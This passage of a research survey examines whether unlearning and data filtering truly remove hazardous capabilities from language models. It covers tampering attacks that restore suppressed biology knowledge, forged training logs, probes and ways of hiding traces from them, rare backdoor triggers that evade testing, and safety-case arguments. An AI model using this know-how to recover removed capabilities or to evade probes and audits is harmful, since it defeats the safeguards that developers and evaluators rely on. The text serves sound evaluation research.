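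Even the second reference is hard to specify for some abilities. A developer would have to find every training example that contributes to the ability, and Triantafillou and colleagues accept that for a general ability, such as detecting edges in images, there may be no natural set of examples to leave out. Hacking seems to be partly a general ability, since much of it is ordinary programming. A model trained without computer code would be a poor standard for a coding assistant, and one trained without texts about attacks might still learn to attack.

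### Facts that a model can work out

A model retrained without a fact may also deduce it. Suppose a model forgets that Rosa is Leo's grandmother but remembers that Rosa is Ines's mother and Ines is Leo's mother. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of forgetting superficial. Deep unlearning requires that the forgotten fact can't be deduced from the facts the model retains, ideally with as few other facts removed as possible.

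*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) treats this as a graph problem. Its method queries the model and examines its internal representations to find the chains that support a fact. It then computes a *minimum cut*, which breaks every chain by removing links with the lowest possible total weight. A link shared by several chains is a good one to remove.

Deep unlearning is a stricter standard than matching a retrained model. A model trained on everything except the sentence about Leo's grandmother would still deduce the answer. Under the retraining standard this is correct behaviour, which is appropriate for someone who only wants a document's influence removed. A developer who wants nobody to obtain the fact from the model needs a different standard. The retrained model is therefore the right reference for the claim of *no head start*, but not for the claim that a capability is *out of reach*.

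Inferable facts also make testing harder. An evaluator usually has no retrained model to compare against, because a developer who had one could release it instead. Yang and Yeung's screen therefore uses facts the model never learned to estimate the right amount of forgetting. This works for invented facts unconnected to anything else, but it failed on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, where the style of the retained answers makes much of the forgotten answers predictable. The retrained model's loss was about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, compared with about 8 on questions about new topics. By the 8-nat standard, all 16 unlearned models had forgotten too little in each of three runs, and a perfectly retrained model would also have failed.

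Yang and Yeung prove a theorem about when an evaluator does not need the retrained model. The evaluator has a set of unlearned models and knows each one's loss on the forgotten facts, the losses on never-learned facts, and a measure of each model's side effects. She has to choose a model that is close to the retrained one and has forgotten at least as much. Under two assumptions, a rule that always chooses correctly exists if and only if she can calculate the retrained model's loss on the forgotten facts from what she knows.

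To prove that she needs the target, suppose that two situations look identical to her but have different targets. Any fixed rule chooses the same model in both. The proof assumes that no model is acceptable in both, so the rule is wrong in at least one. Conversely, if she can calculate the target, she can discard every model that falls short of it and choose the remaining one with the smallest side effects. The proof also assumes that this model is close enough to the retrained one. Yang and Yeung describe both assumptions as strong. The theorem does not cover an evaluator who can read the weights or knows how the developer trained the model.

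Cases where the retained data imply a fact can look identical to cases where they don't, so the evaluator needs a way to tell them apart. Yang and Yeung suggest giving the base model the supporting evidence in its prompt and comparing its loss on the fact with that of the model that learned it. If the losses are similar, the fact is inferable. In 25 trials with facts that were inferable to different degrees, the ranking from this estimate had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ranking. The test requires the evaluator to know the supporting evidence, which may be easy for a family tree and difficult for a laboratory method.

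### Why the final weights cannot prove what happened

A developer who retrained a model without the unwanted data, or filtered that data out from the start, may want to prove it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the finished model isn't enough to prove this, because different data can lead to the same weights. For example, if a "model" is just the average of its data, training on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2, and so does retraining on 1 and 3 after the 2 is removed.

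A log of the training run is not enough either. Each training step depends on the average gradient over a batch of examples, so a dishonest developer can find every step that used the forbidden example, try other batches until one changes the weights by almost the same amount in the same direction, and log that one instead. An auditor who repeats the steps has to tolerate small discrepancies, because different hardware rounds differently. Thudi and colleagues tested this kind of forgery on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 examples, the forged steps missed the logged weights by about one part in a million. They present this as a first demonstration, and a stricter check might catch the forgery.

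They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, and that a developer's claim needs an outside audit of which procedure it ran. They suggest *verifiable computation* as one approach, in which a developer proves that it carried out a calculation as stated. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likewise calls definitions based on a retrained model "generally not auditable" and replaces the retrained model with a statistical test of independence. But that test concerns a model's outputs, so passing it does not by itself show what fine-tuning would bring back.

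Forgery threatens privacy claims more than capability claims. The weights may not show whether a company used someone's medical record. But a model's head start in learning virology depends on the weights the developer releases, however it arrived at them, and an evaluator who has those weights can fine-tune them and measure how fast the model learns.

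## How much fine-tuning brings a removed capability back?

Fine-tuning makes removal a matter of degree. An evaluator chooses a level of performance, then measures T(M), the amount of training the tested model M needs to reach it, and T(R), the amount needed by a reference model R that never learned the capability.

A capability is *out of reach* for an attacker limited to an amount B of training if T(M) is greater than B. M has *no head start* if T(M)/T(R) is at least 1. Either claim can hold without the other, as the two calculators showed.

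T(M) is the least fine-tuning that restores the capability, but an experiment measures only how much fine-tuning was needed with the procedures researchers tried. The measured amount is therefore an upper bound, which a better procedure can lower. The ratio of two measured amounts is not a bound in either direction, because a better procedure may lower one amount more than the other.

### Unlearning applied to a finished model

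Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model. The methods had to remove the knowledge measured by WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of four-option biology questions used as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to bioweapons. Guessing scores 25 per cent on it. The researchers saved eight versions from each method, added one published model, and attacked all 65 with five attacks that searched for prompts and six that tampered with the weights or activations. No fine-tuning attack took more than 16 steps or used more than 128 examples.

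The table shows the best version from three of the methods. RMU and Circuit-Breaking scramble a model's activations on the unwanted subject, while TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The last column gives a conversation score out of 10.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
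| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit-Breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

When tested with prompts alone, Circuit-Breaking appeared to have removed nearly all of the capability, but tampering brought most of it back. Tampering restored more than 30 points for every method that left the model usable. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by over 25 points. TAR resisted tampering, but its model struggled to write fluent text, and a broken model may be hard to teach anything.

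Che and colleagues had no version of Llama trained without biology text, so their experiment measures T(M) but not T(R). Still, 128 examples can hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand benchmark questions, so most of the recovered knowledge was probably already in the weights.

Fine-tuning also helps to evaluate models whose weights stay private. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. AISI then ran a prompt attack it had kept secret from the researchers who built the defences, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models. A developer can therefore fine-tune its own model to get a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might bring out. This estimate is not a guaranteed upper limit, because prompts recovered more on a few models. It can also be far too cautious. With Circuit-Breaking, tampering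 reached 66 per cent and prompts only 28.

Newer methods have slowed recovery without stopping it. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, change only the parts of the network that matter most for the unwanted capability, and steer the changes away from directions that general ability depends on. On Qwen3-8B, their method cut the average score on WMDP's biology, chemistry and hacking questions from 62.1 to 38.9 per cent and kept 95.8 per cent of general performance. They then took models produced by several methods, all scoring about 40 per cent, and briefly retrained them on the unwanted subject. Their own model recovered more slowly than the alternatives that recovered most, but they describe the effect as "delayed rather than prevented".

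How long a defence appears to last also depends on how hard the attacker searches for good training settings. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general score by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search can select a badly damaged model. One version of Qwen3-8B, for example, became more compliant while its general score fell from 59 to 18 per cent. Even with the limit, the most harmful result for every model was above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

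TamperBench tests whether models keep refusing, so these scores don't measure whether knowledge was removed, but they show how much a verdict can depend on the attacker's budget. The defence Booster lowered the harmfulness score of an attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker had at most 64 steps and only 2 per cent of the training data was harmful. Against a full-strength attack, neither Booster nor a version of TAR kept the score below 0.82 on any of three models. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues that found the same pattern across the field. Developers often reported that their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent testers found that the best defences resisted several hundred.

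### Models that never read the material

The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained are themselves reference models, apart from whatever slipped through the filter. Fine-tuning them measures T(R).

These models have 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the main training set. The unfiltered model scored about 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. So O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

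The attack was about 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the benchmark's subjects. The filtered models resisted it better than unfiltered models with Circuit-Breaking did. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the advantage over methods applied after training is more than an order of magnitude. If that estimate is right, a suppressed model has a large head start, with a ratio T(M)/T(R) below one-tenth.

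They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit-Breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The answers that returned when Circuit-Breaking failed must have come from the weights, as with the invented authors' names that unrelated questions restored.

Filtering may not work this well for everything a developer wants to remove. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the models were not reliably harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can learn from all kinds of text.

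### Damaging the weights and repairing them

Filtering requires a developer to label the whole training set and train again. Lee and colleagues tried to get the same protection for less with a method called UNDO. It partly destroys the weights of a suppressed model, then trains the damaged copy to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. Each damaged weight is

> (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

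where β sets the size of the noise. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α at 1 nothing of the old weights is left. Training continues until the copy regains 95 per cent of the suppressed model's performance on the material it should keep, or has gone through the training data once.

Lee and colleagues score the UNDO model on a scale where the suppressed model gets 0 and a model retrained on perfectly filtered data gets 1. Suppose that, after the same attack, the suppressed model solves 80 per cent of multiplication problems, the filtered model 20 per cent and the UNDO model 35 per cent. The UNDO model is then 45 points below the suppressed model, and the filtered model is 60 points below it, so UNDO scores 45/60, or 0.75.

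In the experiment with English and Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to α, and even α = 0.2 helped. In the arithmetic experiment, clear gains began only at about α = 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched retraining on filtered data with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data. For a large developer, the reduction in labelling may matter more than the reduction in compute, since UNDO still uses most of the compute of a full training run.

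The evidence on a realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B with α at 0.25 and repaired the model on text equal to 0.015 per cent of its original training data. UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP knowledge, but the model's score on a general knowledge exam was 4.88 per cent lower on average, and other robust methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, which is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a longer repair of a model like this gives the results seen in the small ones.

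### Harder to teach than a model that never learned

UNDO is meant to make a model as robust as a filtered one. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, try to make a model more robust than that. They train models on filtered text, but after every 50 ordinary steps they take one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which adds about 2 per cent to the training compute.

The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The filter removed the most strongly medical documents, up to 20 per cent of all tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a medical research database, until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table gives the results for models with about a billion weights. Token filtering, which Rathi and Radford proposed earlier in 2026, hides individual medical words instead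 of removing whole documents.

| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Relative to filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

RMU looks better here than in the experiments on Llama, where a few steps of fine-tuning undid it. But Glarou and Jaggi applied it to the filtered model, which had little medical knowledge to lose. The 0.15 million tokens therefore show only that scrambling the activations of a model with little medical knowledge delays its learning by about half. They don't show that a model that has unlearned medical knowledge regains it more slowly than a filtered model acquires it.

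With suppression during training, the ratio T(M)/T(R) is about 20. It was 3 for the smallest models, with 113 million weights, and grew with each increase in size, although the researchers used a gentler setting for the largest. They trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance. Timing seems essential. When they applied gradient ascent on the same documents to a finished model with 521 million weights, the ratio was only 1.06, compared with 13.5 for suppression throughout training.

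Missing knowledge alone cannot explain a ratio of 20, because a model that had never learned medicine would have a ratio of 1. The suppressed model's weights make medicine harder to learn. In the two-weight network, a small b similarly slowed learning without storing anything. The amount of fine-tuning needed to relearn a capability therefore depends on both what a model retains and how easily its weights change in the required direction. If a model kept some knowledge but its weights also made relearning harder, the two effects could cancel and give a ratio of 1, as if it had never learned.

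Glarou and Jaggi describe a related risk of suppressing a subject without filtering it. A large enough model might learn medicine from the ordinary training steps and keep it despite the suppression. They do not settle whether their models are slow to learn because the models retain less or because they organise what they know differently.

An evaluator could partly separate the two effects by also teaching both models an unrelated subject. If the tested model learns everything slowly, its slowness is weak evidence about the removed capability. All the fine-tuning in *DETER* used PubMed, so its results don't rule out general slowness. The suppressed model is at least much less damaged than the TAR model. Its loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's, and it did better on biology questions than the model with token filtering.

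Poor performance before fine-tuning is no guide to how much fine-tuning a model needs to recover a capability. Glarou and Jaggi trained two versions of a model with 224 million weights that differed mainly in whether ordinary and suppression steps shared the optimiser's running statistics. Loss on PubMed rose by 25.2 in the version that shared them and by 8.1 in the other. Yet the version that shared them needed only 2.5 times as much fine-tuning as a filtered model, compared with 3.4 times for the other.

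O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make filtered models harder to teach by mixing false statements about biology into the last stage of training. The models may have learned slightly more slowly during the attack, but the false documents often raised their benchmark scores. The researchers suspect that even false text familiarised the models with the subject and helped them guess.

### Why filtering looks weak in one study and strong in another

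In *DETER*, a filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models were still resistant after 305 million tokens, about 3,000 times as many. These results can both be right because the studies measured different things.

Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text. Before fine-tuning, the filtered model with a billion weights had a loss on PubMed only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's, which means it gave the correct next token about four-fifths as much probability on average. Fine-tuning closed this gap in two or three steps. Much of a medical article is ordinary grammar and scientific phrasing, so a model can improve its predictions without learning much medicine.

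The same researchers also tested the models on medical questions, and those results look much more like O'Brien and colleagues'. The table shows the gap in loss on the correct answers between each model with 521 million weights and the unfiltered one. The last column gives that gap once the model had caught up on PubMed text.

| Method | Tokens to catch up on PubMed | Gap on questions before | Gap on questions after |
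| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering | 0.12 million | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.16 million | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Token filtering | 0.18 million | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Filtering with suppression | 1.58 million | 5.33 | 2.32 |

Fine-tuning let the filtered model match the unfiltered one at predicting articles but did not improve its answers. So a little fine-tuning can give a model a capability it never learned, but it gave these models only the ability to predict medical prose. Learning to answer medical questions would have taken more fine-tuning, and this table does not show how much more.

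How suppression compares with other methods also depends on the measure. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the largest model to 16 million tokens, suppression still did better than ordinary filtering on the medical questions, but it no longer did better than token filtering.

The amount of fine-tuning needed also depends on the baseline the filtered model has to match. In *DETER*, that baseline was an unfiltered model of the same size, and the largest of these was trained on only about 20 billion tokens. Such a model has little medical knowledge, so it is easy to match. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* had nearly seven times as many weights and was trained on more than 25 times as much text.

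The difference in subject may also contribute to the gap between the results. Medicine overlaps with biology and everyday health, which remain in the filtered text, whereas many WMDP-Bio questions depend on specific findings that a model has to have read. Because the studies also differ in measure, size and the level that counts as recovery, they cannot show how much each factor contributes. But the PubMed and question results come from the same models, so the choice of measure alone can make a large difference.

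### Which attacker each claim covers

Each claim of resistance holds only up to a certain budget, and some of the budgets are very small.

| Claim | Budget within which it held | What happened beyond it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit-Breaking removes biology knowledge from Llama (Che and colleagues) | prompt attacks | most of it returned within 16 steps |
| Booster keeps Qwen3-8B refusing (Hossain and colleagues) | 64 steps, 2% harmful data | it failed at full strength |
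| Suppression keeps PubMed loss above the unfiltered model's (Glarou and Jaggi) | about 2 million tokens | the model caught up |
| UNDO matches filtering in small models (Lee and colleagues) | 500 steps | not tested |
| Filtering keeps biology scores low (O'Brien and colleagues) | 305 million tokens | not tested |

The last claim also assumes that the attacker does not put the relevant abstracts in the prompt after fine-tuning.

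Token counts are a useful measure of an attack's difficulty only if the attacker lacks text. Medical articles are free, so the twentyfold ratio in *DETER* means about fifty more training steps for an attacker. Glarou and Jaggi call these budgets small, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 per cent of the tokens the model was trained on. Computation is not much of an obstacle either. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and they point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

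O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the harder thing to get. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, which cover only harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Text about real weapons could be much harder to collect, in which case needing twenty times as much of it would be a serious obstacle. But an attacker might manage with a small amount of very good text. O'Brien and colleagues note that nobody yet understands how the effort put into a dataset relates to what a model learns from it.

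## Can examining the inside of the model settle the question?

Fine-tuning shows only what comes back with the data and settings an evaluator tries. An evaluator who has the weights could instead look inside the model for what is left, just as anyone who opens calculator A can see its table. Kodama and colleagues did this with two-layer networks, where they could read from the weights which clauses a network detects. Nobody can read a large language model's weights this way, so researchers usually train a second, much smaller program to examine its activations.

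### What a probe can show

This second program is a *probe*. Researchers run the model on labelled texts, record its activations at some layer, and train the probe to predict each text's label from those activations. A *linear* probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. The multipliers define a direction in the space of activations. If the probe classifies new texts correctly, the activations contain information that correlates with the label.

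That information may not be what the researchers were looking for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a part-of-speech probe that works by detecting how common each word is. A powerful probe may also do the task itself. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that in a deterministic model the input constrains all later activations. If a model only passes two digits along, a probe that can learn to multiply will compute their product from the activations. Researchers therefore often train the same probe on shuffled labels and measure how far the real result exceeds that baseline.

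A negative result is harder to interpret. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that if a probe gives different outputs for two prompts, the model's internal states must differ, but that different states can also produce the same output if the probe merges them. For example, a probe that adds two activations returns 5 for both (2, 3) and (4, 1). Matching outputs show that the states are the same only if the probe gives a different output for every state.

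### What a probe finds after unlearning

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, looked for traces of memorised text. They found that a probe can always tell one memorised passage from one other passage, because it only has to recognise the words. So they trained a probe on several pairs, each with a text the model could recite, such as the MIT software licence, and a paraphrase it could not. They then tested the probe on a new pair, which it can classify only if memorised texts have something in common. As a control, they measured how well a probe separates two paraphrases when the model has memorised neither.

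In Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million weights, accuracy averaged 35 percentage points higher on the real pairs than on the control pairs. In Mistral-7B the gap was 30 points. Some of this gap has nothing to do with memory, because a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights, which cannot have memorised anything, still had a gap of 19 points on a slightly smaller set of texts. The trained model had a gap of 32 points on the same texts. The two models differed more at the last layer, where the gap was 24 points for the trained model and −4 for the random one.

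Rupa and Andy then trained a very small language model to recite one invented secret and tried to remove it with five published unlearning methods. Four of them suppressed the secret almost completely, and the probe's accuracy was 100 per cent after all five. But this is weak evidence that the secret remained in the model, because with a single secret the probe may again be detecting words.

Their experiment with nine secrets is more informative. One method, which edits the weights directly, cut the model's probability of reciting a secret from 0.978 to less than 0.0001, but the probe still classified every held-out prompt correctly. In another run, they trained the model to imitate a clean teacher, which had seen the same prompts with a new random continuation each time. The student's probability of reciting a secret fell to about 0.00003, and the student predicted other text almost exactly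 as well as the teacher. The probe's best accuracy was 92 per cent on the student and 66 per cent on the teacher. Like Lee and colleagues' imitator, the student started from its old weights and kept something its teacher lacked.

The comparison with the teacher is better evidence than a perfect score because it shows what the probe finds in a model that never memorised the secrets. But the student may not have kept the secrets themselves. The probe separates prompts whose continuations the model once memorised from other prompts, and a network could still recognise the first group after losing the continuations.

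Rupa and Andy also fine-tuned edited models on the secret until they gave it a probability above 0.9. This took one to three gradient steps, depending on which weights the edit had changed. They did not repeat the test on a model that had never seen the secret, so they measured T(M) but not T(R). Any model might learn one short string in a few steps. The counts are also too coarse to rank the edits, since the unedited model, which could already recite the secret, also took two steps. When they fine-tuned an edited model for fifty steps on background text without the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.003.

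### Erasing what the probe detects

*Probe-geometry alignment* is Rupa and Andy's erasure method. It trains the model until memorised texts and their paraphrases have nearly the same value along the probe's direction at each chosen layer. A second term in the loss helps preserve ordinary predictions. The direction shifts as the weights change, so on Pythia-70M they refitted the probe every 25 steps.

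The method made a typical token of the memorised texts about 26 times less likely, while a typical token of other text became only 11 per cent less likely. Refusal training, the existing method that did the least damage, made memorised tokens about 3 times less likely and other tokens 21 per cent less likely.

When Rupa and Andy trained a new probe on the last layer, it misclassified every held-out text. A probe with no information would be right about half the time, so an auditor would be wrong to report an accuracy of zero as complete erasure. Flipping all of this probe's answers makes it right every time. The method had reversed the difference between the two kinds of text without removing it. Rupa and Andy therefore report the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, which here is 100 per cent.

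These figures for Pythia-70M are noisy because they come from only seven or eight pairs of texts. With shuffled labels, the best corrected accuracy across five layers reached 93 per cent about one time in twenty.

The method also worked only on the last token of each text. A probe trained on activations averaged over all the tokens still reached 96 per cent accuracy. When Rupa and Andy extended the method to these averages, a linear probe's accuracy fell to between 55 and 57 per cent in the middle layers. But a non-linear probe reached 79 per cent at one of those layers, and accuracy at the final layer was still 93 per cent. An auditor who had tried only a linear probe on the middle layers would have detected almost none of the remaining information.

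Their relearning test covered the earlier edits but not models treated with probe-geometry alignment, so it is still unknown whether hiding the trace from a probe makes the text any slower to relearn.

### Information the model does not use

A probe can detect information that plays no part in the model's output. Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from Pythia-70M's activations at one layer, which cut the gap at that layer from 64 points to 16. The model still recited the memorised texts, with each token at most 11 per cent less likely on average. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result from altering individual features inside a model. Many of the features that a probe used had little effect on the model's answers, though some affected both the probe and the answers.

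A model may answer a question wrongly while a probe can still recover the right answer from its activations. One experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined only trials in which the model chose the wrong candidate. A linear probe on the last layer identified the right one on 74 per cent of these trials, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

Information that remains in the model can matter even if the model does not use it, because fine-tuning may connect it to the output again. An evaluator still has to fine-tune the model to find out whether this information helps it relearn the capability faster.

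### Measuring sensitivity to training

Fine-tuning works through gradients, so an evaluator can also examine those. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) calculates how steeply the loss on a text changes with each weight, squares the result and averages it over many texts. In the two-weight example, where both networks output 0 and the target is 1, this value for the weight *a* is 100 when b = 10 and 0.01 when b = 0.1. The measure can therefore distinguish networks with identical outputs. The paper's main score, CoFi, is the relative change in the full list of these values between the original model and the unlearned one.

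They calculate CoFi on text the model should forget, on related text it should keep, and on general text from Wikipedia. The related text shows whether an update spread to neighbouring knowledge. One method shifted CoFi by 7.6 per cent on the text to forget and by 17.8 per cent on the related text, although accuracy on related questions fell by only 6.6 per cent.

Ataee and Triantafillou then briefly retrained eleven unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the forgotten material, which came from the WMDP benchmark's biology and hacking questions.

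| Unlearned models | CoFi shift on text to forget | CoFi shift on general text | Accuracy regained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three that hardly changed | under 0.1% | under 1% | under 1 point |
| Five that changed mainly on the subject | 6.1 to 7.6% | 0.2 to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Three that changed everywhere | 2.8 to 14.2% | 11.4 to 15.3% | at most 1.2 points |

Across all eleven models, the shift on the text to forget had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy regained. Models with a larger shift tended to recover more, so a large shift is not a sign of thorough removal. Part of the correlation arises because the three models that hardly changed had forgotten almost nothing, so they had little to regain. Among the five in the middle row, the one with the largest shift had lost only 9 per cent of its original accuracy, so it also had little to regain.

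The shift on general text is more useful because it separates resistance to relearning from general collapse. The three models in the last row predicted general text hundreds of times worse than before, and their accuracy on the forgotten subject had fallen to chance. A tester who looked only at the accuracy regained might mistake this collapse for resistance to tampering. An ordinary test of general ability would also have revealed the collapse, as Ataee and Triantafillou's own accuracy figures did.

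They do not treat a large shift as proof of removal, since it may reflect removal, suppression or a new route to the same knowledge. They also had no model retrained without the material, so nobody knows what shift true removal would produce.

### How much depends on the quality of the probe

Srivastava, whose black-box bounds show how rare triggers can defeat testing, also gives a theorem for evaluators who can use a probe. In its setup, the model has a hidden state that is on when the prompt is a trigger and off otherwise. The probe reports "on" with probability α₁ when the state is on, and "off" with probability α₀ when the state is off. Its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

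An evaluator who knows α₀ and α₁ can correct for the probe's mistakes. If a fraction p of users' prompts are triggers, the probe reports "on" for a fraction

> q = γp + (1 − α₀)

of them, and she can solve this for p. Suppose α₀ = 0.95 and α₁ = 0.85, so γ = 0.8. If the probe reports "on" for 21 per cent of prompts, the trigger rate is (0.21 − 0.05)/0.8, or 20 per cent.

To estimate the deployment risk to within t, with probability at least 1 − η, Srivastava's theorem requires m prompts from deployment and another m from testing, where

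> m ≥ 18/(γ²t²) × ln(12/η)

With t and η both 0.05, this is about 39,500 for a perfect probe, 61,700 for γ = 0.8 and 987,000 for γ = 0.2. The formula does not contain the trigger rate in testing, so looking inside the model seems to remove the main obstacle to black-box testing.

Much of this gain comes from the assumptions, one of which is that the evaluator has a sample of users' prompts. If she can also grade the model's answers to them, the inequality used in Srivastava's proof gives the same accuracy from about 740 graded answers, without a probe.

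The other assumption is that she knows how good the probe is. To measure α₁ she needs examples of triggers, and she has few. Suppose she measures it on triggers she planted herself and gets 0.85, but for the model's real triggers it is 0.05, the same as the probe's rate of false positives. The probe then reads "on" for 5 per cent of prompts whatever the true trigger rate, and her formula gives (0.05 − 0.05)/0.8 = 0. Testing more prompts would only make her more confident in the wrong answer. Srivastava points out that the triggers in the black-box proofs form no cluster in a model's activations, so in the worst case a good probe may not be available.

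The theorem's formula for estimating how harmful triggers are is also flawed. Srivastava's check of the formula omits a factor for how common triggers are, and the formula can be badly wrong when they are rare. For example, with the γ = 0.8 probe, a harm of 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere, and one trigger in every 100,000 test prompts, almost every "on" is a false alarm. The formula then estimates the harm on triggers at about 0.0002 instead of 1. The flaw doesn't affect the estimate of the trigger rate.

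### Proving that two networks agree

Probes and samples both leave some prompts unchecked, whereas a formal proof can cover every input in a region. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses two definitions of equivalence. Two networks are *ε-equivalent* on a region if their outputs differ by less than ε for every input in it, and *Top-1 equivalent* if they give the same option the highest score for every input in it. Neither implies the other. For example, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 are close to scores of 0.49 and 0.51, but the highest-scoring option is different.

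A verification tool passes the whole region through the networks at once and tracks the range each value could take. For example, suppose one network computes max(0, x) and another computes max(0, 0.9x), with x between 0 and 1. Their separate ranges are 0 to 1 and 0 to 0.9, which allows a difference of up to 1. *Differential* verification tracks the difference itself through the layers. In this example the difference is 0.1x, so the method can prove that it never exceeds 0.1.

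Deciding either kind of equivalence is coNP-complete for networks built from such functions. Anyone can quickly check whether two networks disagree on a given input, but no known method can quickly rule out disagreement on all inputs in every case. Teuber and colleagues tested their tool on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits and particle physics. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, compared compressed networks with their originals on benchmarks of similar size, and made the task easier by allowing the two to disagree on a small share of inputs. That may be reasonable for a compressed image classifier, but all the inputs containing a rare trigger could fall within that share.

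*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge even for proofs about a single network. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are harder still. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that for a simplified kind, in which each position attends to only one other, deciding equivalence can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformers. It also cites a proof that no algorithm can verify transformers with ordinary attention and unlimited numerical precision, though this does not cover real models, whose precision is fixed. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), only a few works have addressed the verification of transformers.

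Tools for checking equivalence exist for large models, but they serve a different purpose. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes one that proves two implementations compute the same function, for instance after engineers have rearranged the operations and the layout of the weights. It does not compare an unlearned model with a separately trained one.

If someone did prove that M and R give every reply to every prompt with nearly the same probability, the proof would supply the ε that the nε bound needs, and so cover every program that only calls the model. It would not cover fine-tuning. The two-weight networks with a = 0 are easy to prove equivalent, yet they behave differently after a single training step. A proof that covered fine-tuning would have to treat the training procedure as part of the program, so it would have to cover possible training sets as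 well as prompts and track the weights of both models through every gradient step.

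## What must a developer assume when arguing that a model is unable?

Tests, fine-tuning, probes and proofs all leave some contexts unchecked. A developer who wants to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it cannot do something dangerous has to make assumptions about those contexts. The developer can write these assumptions down in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

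In an *inability argument*, the developer claims that the system cannot do the harmful thing even without safeguards, whereas a *control argument* relies on the safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls inability the simplest and best understood argument, and sets out step by step what it would look like for hacking.

### Four premises

Their template starts from a threat, such as a technical non-expert who uses the model to attack critical national infrastructure. The developer then chooses *proxy tasks* to stand in for the real attack, in this case "capture the flag" challenges, where the solver has to find a string hidden in a target system. The developer also sets a threshold for the non-expert's performance with the model, here that of a "cybersecurity apprentice". If performance stays below the threshold, the developer concludes that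 the model does not enable this attack.

The conclusion that a model is unable to help with an attack depends first on the choice of tasks. A model that fails a proxy task may still help with the attack if the task is harder than the attack or needs a skill that the attack does not. To set the threshold, the developer also has to know how people at each skill level score without the model, but volunteers in an experiment may lack a real attacker's motivation. Goemans and colleagues add that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly.

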